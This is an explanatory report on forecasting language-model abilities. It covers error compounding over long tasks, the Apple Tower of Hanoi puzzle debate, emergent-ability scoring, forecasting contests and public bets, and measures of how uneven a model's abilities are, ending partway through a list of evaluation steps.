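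Another test measured the longest list of numbers each model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six.

If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,940. These step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.95%, would be hard to tell apart on a short test. The estimates are rough because a model can add a list in any order and may not work through it one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where order matters. Again, the models could do very little without reasoning and much more with it.

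### Errors that spread and errors that models correct

Self-conditioning makes the simple formula too optimistic, because the error rate rises as mistakes accumulate. The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, then notice and correct it. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun, in a 2024 interview, called the formula's assumption of independent errors a strong one.

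*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page from Stanford, describes an alternative in which a model can go off track and recover. If the model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each step when on track and a chance $r$ of recovering when off track, then over a long run it is on track a fraction $r/(r+e)$ of the time. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, it has about a 91% chance of being on track after 1,000 steps. Without recovery, that chance is about 0.004%.

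Whether a model can recover from an error depends on the task. It can't change a digit already written in a final answer, but it can revise its working before it answers. A program that checks every step, such as the proof checker Lean, makes recovery much easier because the model can discard a rejected step and try again. This may help explain how models that still make mistakes on very long sums can complete long proofs.

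### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

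Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed by eight. Other reasoning models failed in much the same way. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also began to write less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

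The collapse alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because ordinary slips could produce a similar one. A model with a 50% chance of making at least one error in any 100 moves would solve about 17% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than one in 1,000 ten-disk puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt, and it didn't help. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign of failed execution, since the models had already followed a correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. That reading is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi results but less convincing for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The method supplied there was to try each possible move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

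Two other results are harder to explain as random slips. Claude completed more than 100 moves correctly with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. At a constant error rate, the first mistake shouldn't come sooner just because more moves remain. The models also did badly on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, and the models made errors as early as the fourth.

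### The joke reply and Apple's answer

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire". The Decoder describes the rebuttal as filled with errors, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it on similar grounds. But Kellogg thought it identified real problems in Apple's study. Shin (2025), who had presented it to a journal club as genuine research and then published a correction, also thought it raised legitimate concerns.

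One of its criticisms was plainly right, because Apple had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. The revised version of Apple's paper includes only smaller puzzles.

The reply's claim about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, so it can't explain failures at eight. Lawsen accepts this in a corrected version and suggests that models choose to stop early. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not the wrong moves Apple found in eight-disk puzzles, the first of which typically came after about 40 moves.

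Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawrence Chan of METR made a similar point in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. According to The Decoder, he argued that a model that can't list the more than 32,000 moves in the required format can still write a program that produces them.

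Writing such a program shows that a model can state the rule, but not that it worked the rule out, since the solution is well known and probably in its training data. It also doesn't show that the model can follow the rule for thousands of moves. Apple's researchers reply that they wanted to test this kind of step-by-step work, so allowing tools would have defeated the purpose.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether models fail on long lists of moves because of unlucky token choices. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely one. It still collapsed, at eight disks. With random choices, it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Unlucky choices are therefore not the main cause. The experiment doesn't rule out other slips, because a model's most likely next token can also be wrong.

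Apple's better answer is that models also fail on short puzzles, such as 11-move River Crossing puzzles. A model making independent slips would have to get about 6% of its moves wrong to fail half of these, yet some of the same models could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. So the difficulty in River Crossing must lie mainly in choosing the moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

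### Smaller stages and a million moves

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. This should have helped if long answers were the problem, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

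Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further with a weaker model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering. In each call, the system gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

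If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. With only one call per move at the same accuracy, it would have practically no chance.

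The error rate for single moves hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. This suggests that individual moves don't get harder in a larger puzzle when the model has a strategy and an accurate record of the position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had used prompts based on Apple's standard ones, which contain no strategy, so their model may have failed because it had to work out mid-puzzle what to do next.

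The million-move result is evidence against the idea that errors must eventually ruin any long task. It is only weak evidence about whether a model could have planned the task, because people supplied the strategy and divided the work into single moves.

### How to tell a slip from a missing rule

Four kinds of observation could help to separate the two explanations.

| Observation | If the model slips | If the model lacks the rule |
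|---|---|---|
| Position of errors | Scattered, and no earlier in longer problems | Concentrated at a new length or in one kind of step |
| Type of error | Different when the model tries again | The same mistake each time |
| Corrected history | The next step is usually right | The next step is still wrong |
| New format | Early steps are right, with perhaps more slips later | Errors from the start |

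A single failure can show signs of both faulty execution and faulty reasoning. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. This looks like an execution error, because every odd-numbered move in the standard solution uses the smallest disk, and the model had followed this pattern 11 times before breaking it at move 23. But it then made more illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, the number of moves a six-disk puzzle requires, so it may have been partly reproducing a familiar solution.

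The type of error can also show whether a model has lost track of the position or has no plan. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Better execution of single moves therefore wouldn't have solved the puzzle.

Failure in a new format doesn't settle whether a model's reasoning or its execution is at fault, because unfamiliar notation can make anyone more prone to slips. For example, reasoning models can add in both binary and decimal, but they are worse at binary. The first few steps are therefore better evidence of whether a model knows the method than the final score is.

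Asking a model the same question again is probably the easiest way to tell slips in execution from failures of reasoning. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times, which is good evidence that its errors were slips. Yet in the full puzzle a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Sinha and colleagues found that voting improved a Gemma 3 model's running sums only slightly, so many of its mistakes were probably not random. If a model's repeated attempts disagree, a forecaster can reasonably expect voting to help it solve longer problems. If they give the same wrong answer, more votes won't help, and the model will need different training or instructions.

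## How well trends and known failures have predicted later abilities

Forecasts that extrapolate past trends have predicted benchmark scores fairly well up to a year ahead, but they have been too low when developers found a new method, especially in mathematics. Sceptics have usually been right about the models they tested, but their predictions about later models have a mixed record, and some of their best-known bets are still unresolved.

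### Whether GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was foreseeable

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the second-largest version and the largest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists scores on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. A forecaster who had seen only the first two scores would have been unlikely to predict the third.

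Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. As with the steps of a long procedure, if a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, it gets all of an $L$-digit answer right with probability $p^L$. As $p$ rises steadily, the expected number of wrong digits, $L(1-p)$, falls steadily, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. With three-digit answers, GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of $p$ of 22%, 43% and 93%. The middle model is about twice the size of the smallest, and the largest is 13 times the size of the middle one, so $p$ gained about 19 points per doubling of size before the jump and 13 during it. This calculation is rough because many of the sums have four-digit answers and GPT-3's tokens can hold several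 digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how the ability is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden gains became gradual. When they used more test questions, the small models scored slightly above chance, where a short test would have shown zero. More than 92% of the sudden gains that other researchers had listed in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

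Berti and colleagues object that partial credit is the wrong measure for arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% is still a large jump, even if a logarithmic scale makes it look gradual. Performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, also jumped when researchers gave partial credit.

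Berti and colleagues are right that a user needs every digit of a sum to be correct. Partial credit can still help a forecaster if it rises before the number of fully correct answers does, but only when the errors are roughly independent. The small transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication got about 80% of digits right. If those errors had been independent, about 17% of the eight-digit answers would have been completely right, but fewer than 1% were. The models had learned the easy digits and not the middle ones, so their digit score made them look closer to fully correct answers than they were.

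Chance also affects when a jump appears. Zhao and colleagues found that runs of a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters split into successes and failures, as their addition runs had. They replaced the model's last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times larger consistently reached that level. Training a large model many times is too expensive, so forecasters usually see only one run at each size.

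*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the attention patterns that a task relies on. In models with up to 410 million parameters, abilities appeared abruptly during training when the model learned these patterns. This supports the mechanistic view as an explanation, but a researcher who spots a pattern only as it forms gets little advance warning.

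### Testing trends on later models

Schaeffer and colleagues explained a jump that had already happened. A stricter test is to fit a trend to older models and see whether it holds for newer ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of openly available models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of training compute do not exceed, then checked whether that limit still held in the next period.

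On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models within the limit estimated from older models was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a good result, but it doesn't mean the method predicted individual models' scores to within two points. The test was also easier than it sounds. Even a limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6% across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2% for this method, and each test looked only about three months ahead, at amounts of compute that older models had already used.

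Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model on a set of hard competition math problems kept rising, from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On a test of professional knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of each rise may come from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more compute. But the best expected math score also rose at a fixed amount of compute, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better methods.

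*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) shows more directly how a change of method can affect a forecast. The researchers tried to predict how well a model would do on hard problems from how it solved easy ones. They had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used models from the previous half-year to convert its judgements into a scale of ability. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was a fifth of what it would have been if they had assumed that new models were as able as the average older one.

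The method failed badly in mathematics for early 2025, when reasoning models arrived. Its error was 0.24 for the three new models that didn't reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did, and it rated all five too low. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge only roughly halved the error. Eight models is a small sample, and the method isn't a trend line. But in the later periods its error did not grow when a model was much better than the older ones, so it probably failed in early 2025 because the new models worked differently, not merely because they were better.

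### Forecasting contests

The best-known forecasting error comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started in August 2021. Paid forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and that the actual best score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

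Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the closing date, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to a score near 50%. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting track record, about $2,500 for a forecast for 2026. Even for that date, four years later, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

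Google's Minerva model had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without chain of thought. If so, those results contained little information about what Minerva's method could do.

Progress was also faster than forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and somewhat faster on a video benchmark. It was somewhat slower in recognizing images altered to fool the model. This slower progress is only one result, but it fits the sceptics' warning about inputs unlike the training data.

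Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the result on MATH was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. He had looked at the overall trend and listed specific changes that might raise the score, such as larger models and better written reasoning. Most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He also had an advantage over the 2021 forecasters, because Minerva had already shown what the new method could do.

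Forecasters did well again in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected fast progress. The table compares their median end-of-year forecasts with the results. It also includes two forecasts from Steinhardt's contest.

| Year | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
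| 2022 | MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

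The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, although the worst miss in 2022 had been in mathematics. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so many forecasters could see the new method working. This suggests that trends are a better guide in the year after a change of method than in the year before. The forecasters' largest overestimate was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

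Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made a forecast the next year that was too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed instead that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

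METR's November figure was about 40 hours, so the January median seems to have been too low and the March guess too high, though METR changed its tasks in between. Correcting a forecast for one error can easily cause the opposite error.

Cotra also forecast ten particular achievements for 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. If those chances were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of the year. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted two as clearly done: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably also made a simple visual novel. It had met the forecast about publishable mathematics "in spirit", since it could find the proofs but perhaps not explain them well enough for a journal. Planning a wedding was nowhere near done. Cotra judged that overall progress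 was 30% to 50% faster than expected, mostly because of mathematics and games, while practical organizing was about on schedule.

### The sceptics' bets

Sceptics make fewer forecasts that anyone can check, but Gary Marcus has offered several public bets. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. The Next Web (2022) quotes the first two: watch a film and say accurately what is going on, and read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. Marcus offered to bet $100,000, and explains in *Fortune* (Marcus, 2022) that AI would have to do at least three of the five to count as AGI. Musk had not replied by the next day, when Marcus wrote to him in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. The 2029 deadline is still years away.

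Marcus did better when he disputed a bolder forecast, Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against it, and an investor raised the proposed stake to $10 million. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, grades Musk's prediction as a miss.

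Marcus's most carefully worded bet is with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. For Brundage to win, AI can fail only two tasks, so it has to do at least one of these three. The bet has just over a year to run.

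In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Yet the same page shows a 96% chance that AI will achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. With the same beliefs about AI, Marcus could therefore win one bet and lose the other, depending on the deadline and the number of tasks required.

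Matthew Barnett and a partner known as Tamay expected slower AI progress, and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of events would happen by January 2026. The list included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator and one above 80% on every MMLU subject. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market, put their chance of winning at 8% in early 2025.

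Sceptics' claims about existing models have a better record than any of these bets. Marcus was right that MathGLM had not learned to multiply in general, and Dziri and colleagues were right about GPT-4 and four-digit products. Neither claim would have held as a forecast for 2026, when the leading reasoning models multiplied 20-digit numbers. Nogueira and colleagues' 2021 claim that size, compute and data could not solve long addition is harder to judge. The failure was later fixed by marking positions differently, so they may have been right about what wouldn't work.

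### Why the record is hard to score

There are fewer independent tests than forecasts because many of the results share a cause. The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU both came from better language models, and written reasoning helps explain most of the surprises in mathematics since then. A forecaster who underestimated the effect of written reasoning would have gotten many forecasts wrong.

People also tend to record the predictions that attract attention. Only one of the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger came true, but the site collects the "loudest" ones, so this isn't a fair success rate for optimists. Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge. Judges could argue for months about whether a screenplay is worthy of an Oscar, and even Cotra, who tried to be specific, had trouble deciding whether AI had written a publishable mathematics paper. Marcus and Brundage warn readers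 not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds of their bet, so those odds can't show how well he judges probabilities.

The mechanistic view has hardly any public forecasting record. Its predictions have done well on small models in the laboratory, but the forecasting contests covered exam scores and software tasks, and nobody has a theory of what a transformer can learn for those.

### Updating on one repaired failure

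Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster sees transformers fail at long addition and gives equal weight to all three views. By 2024, researchers have trained a transformer on numbers of at most 40 digits and made it add 100-digit numbers, by marking which digits belong together rather than by using a larger model. How much should this change the forecaster's mind about some other failure?

Each view needs to say how likely this outcome was. The numbers below are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees can replace them.

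| View | Starting weight | Chance of a repair within three years | If repaired, chance that marking the columns did it, not size | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | 33% | 20% | 70% | 18% |
| Rising trend | 33% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Task and architecture | 33% | 50% | 90% | 58% |

By Bayes' rule, each view's new weight is proportional to its starting weight times the two chances. The trend view's chances multiply to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the products for all three views add up to 0.77, so its new weight is 0.18 / 0.77, or 23%. The sceptical view made a repair unlikely, but it loses less weight than one might expect because it also implied that any repair would need people who already understood addition.

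Suppose models fail at another task today and researchers know why. If the three views imply the same chances of repair as they did for addition (20%, 60% and 50%), learning how researchers repaired addition raises the forecaster's overall estimate from 43% to 47%. If nobody knows why models fail at the task, the mechanistic view might imply only a 20% chance instead of 50%. The estimate then falls from 33% to 29%, because the way researchers repaired addition shifts weight to the mechanistic view, which implies a low chance of repair for unexplained failures. A forecaster who had heard only that researchers fixed addition, and not how, would have raised the estimate from 33% to 38%.

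The fall depends on the 30% in the fourth column, which is debatable. Many trend forecasters expect progress from new designs as much as from size, so they might put it at 60%, and the estimate for an unexplained failure would then rise slightly, to 35%. Either way, one repair justifies only a small change. Abacus embeddings and position coupling shouldn't count as two further repairs, since they fix the same fault in nearly the same way. Repairing a failure whose cause nobody had known would be much stronger evidence for the trend view.

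## How evaluators should read an uneven profile of abilities

Forecasts start from what models can do now, which is hard to summarise when the same model can prove theorems but miscount the mugs in a photograph. A *jagged profile* is a pattern of abilities that is uneven by human standards, with expert results on some tasks and elementary errors on others. Evaluators of a model with such a profile have to judge whether the low scores will last and how far to trust the high ones.

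The term goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on how AI affects skilled office work. When people used AI for a task beyond its abilities, their performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan, and even highly skilled workers couldn't easily tell where those abilities ended. Any description of these limits also goes out of date. A journal formally published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper came out, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

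### Why human ideas of difficulty mislead

Success on a hard test is good evidence that a person can pass easier ones, because people learn most subjects in roughly the same order. Students learn to add long before they take a university course on proofs, so an examiner can test a mathematician on a theorem without also testing arithmetic. A language model learns from whatever text and practice problems its developers supply, and nothing in that process makes it master arithmetic before proofs.

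GPT-5.2 can write code that simulates complex fluid flows. But in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026), it got the parity of 11000 wrong when asked to answer directly, treating two ones as an odd number. A person who made that mistake would probably be unable to program at all. For GPT-5.2, performance on one of these tasks is poor evidence about performance on the other.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

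Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a preprint from Google DeepMind, propose measuring a model's profile against a human one. An evaluator first chooses what to compare, which could be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. For each task $i$, the model's score $x_i$ becomes a number of standard deviations above or below the human average $\mu_i$:

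$$z_i = \max\left(-C, \min\left(C, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right), \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation among people, and $C$ is a cap, for example 3, that prevents an infinite value when no person can do a task. The jaggedness index $J$ measures how much the $N$ values of $z_i$ spread around their mean $\bar{z}$. A model that is equally far ahead of people on every task has a $J$ of zero.

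Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure the newer model is smoother, mainly because it got better at the puzzles. But part of the change comes from the tests, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics and had almost no room to improve. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a $J$ of about 0.47, however uneven it was at harder problems. In addition, the mathematics baseline comes from experts, and comparing the models with ordinary adults would probably have made both look more jagged. An evaluator who uses $J$ should therefore publish the whole profile and the human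 baselines with it.

### One capability score or several

Epoch AI's index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, reduces a model to a single number. It assumes that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This works fairly well for comparing models with each other, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. It works badly when people join the comparison. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in such collections and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single order of difficulty fits both.

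A 2026 extension of the index therefore scores each model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, the best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with a skilled generalist on the practical tasks. On the puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. The four scores also predicted results left out of the data much better than a single score did.

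The extra detail rests on sparse data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The results stabilized only after the developers assumed that experts match or beat generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The model also adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The developers tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but couldn't get it to converge. The additive version could be badly misleading for a job that fails when any part of it fails.

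Like METR's time horizon, these scales don't measure capability in a natural unit. On Epoch's index, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts for half as much as a rise from 50% to 88% because of the curve the index uses. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and change the relative sizes of these rises. Similarly, $J$ treats one standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual puzzles. This problem mostly doesn't affect rankings, since a model with a higher score is still probably better at the thing tested. But it undermines claims about size, such as that the gap between a model's mathematics and its vision has halved. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by reporting digits, minutes or errors per thousand answers, though each of these describes only the task it comes from.

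### The largest size without a mistake

Sato's *zero-error horizon* is one such measure. It is the largest $n$ for which a model correctly answers every problem of size up to $n$, with a fixed prompt and no randomness in its choice of words. By contrast, horizon length usually marks the point where the success rate has fallen to 50%.

Sato measures the size of a multiplication problem by its larger factor. GPT-5.2, answering directly and without tools, had a zero-error horizon of 126. It got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right, but answered 10314 for 127 × 82, which is 10414. Its horizon was only four for parity, and ten for checking whether a string of brackets balances.

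Checking every problem finds mistakes that a sample would miss. If 127 × 82 were the only error among the products up to 127 × 127, a random sample of 100 would include it less than 1% of the time. The horizon can also distinguish models with the same accuracy. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

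The drawback is that a single error decides the result. The horizon of the 14-billion-parameter version ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how Sato worded the question. Sato suggests testing several wordings and using the lowest figure where safety is critical. Evaluators also can't check every case for long numbers, so to test 100-digit addition they have to combine random samples with deliberately difficult sums.

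### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Many everyday tasks have no obvious size to increase. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and 100% when allowed several tries. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions.

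Requiring four correct answers in a row explains some of that drop. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, gets all four right only about 89% of the time. The selection of questions was also biased, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. The exam is good evidence that strong models still make elementary mistakes, but it overstates how often they make them on easy questions in general.

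Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so perception causes more than its share of errors, but by less than the 73% alone suggests.

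Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text, so a forecaster can't assume that the remedy for long sums will also fix these errors. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), found that models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of counting questions right, even as their overall scores rose. GPT-6 Astra was also worse at perceiving colour than Qwen-3.8-Max, a weaker model overall.

### From a low score to a forecast

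An evaluator who finds a weak spot can take seven steps before forecasting from it.

1. State the setting. Record the exact prompt, whether the model could write out steps or use tools, and how much text it could produce.

2. Increase the length well past the familiar range. The test should include the longest cases that users will bring, along with deliberately hard ones such as long chains of carries.

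3. Repeat the test in different formats and over several runs. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model, yet its score was still 18.3% lower when it had to get every variant of an instruction right. One Gemma model rose from 17th place to seventh under the stricter rule. For small models trained from scratch, the evaluator should also repeat the training with new random seeds. A perfect score on $n$ random problems supports 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 problems.

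4. Classify the errors, starting with the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The real errors may then have an unexpected cause. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, 53% of failures came from misperceiving what was in the image and 41% from misjudging what it implied. Only 5% came from faulty logic, so better logic alone would have fixed few of them.

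5. Try cheap repairs before calling an ability absent. These include written steps, a calculator, a different number format, a few worked examples and a vote among several attempts. If none works, the evaluator should report which ones failed, because "can't do this after five kinds of help" is a much stronger finding than "can't do this".

6. Report both typical performance and the worst case. An average of 98% could mean occasional slips everywhere or complete failure on one kind of problem in 50.

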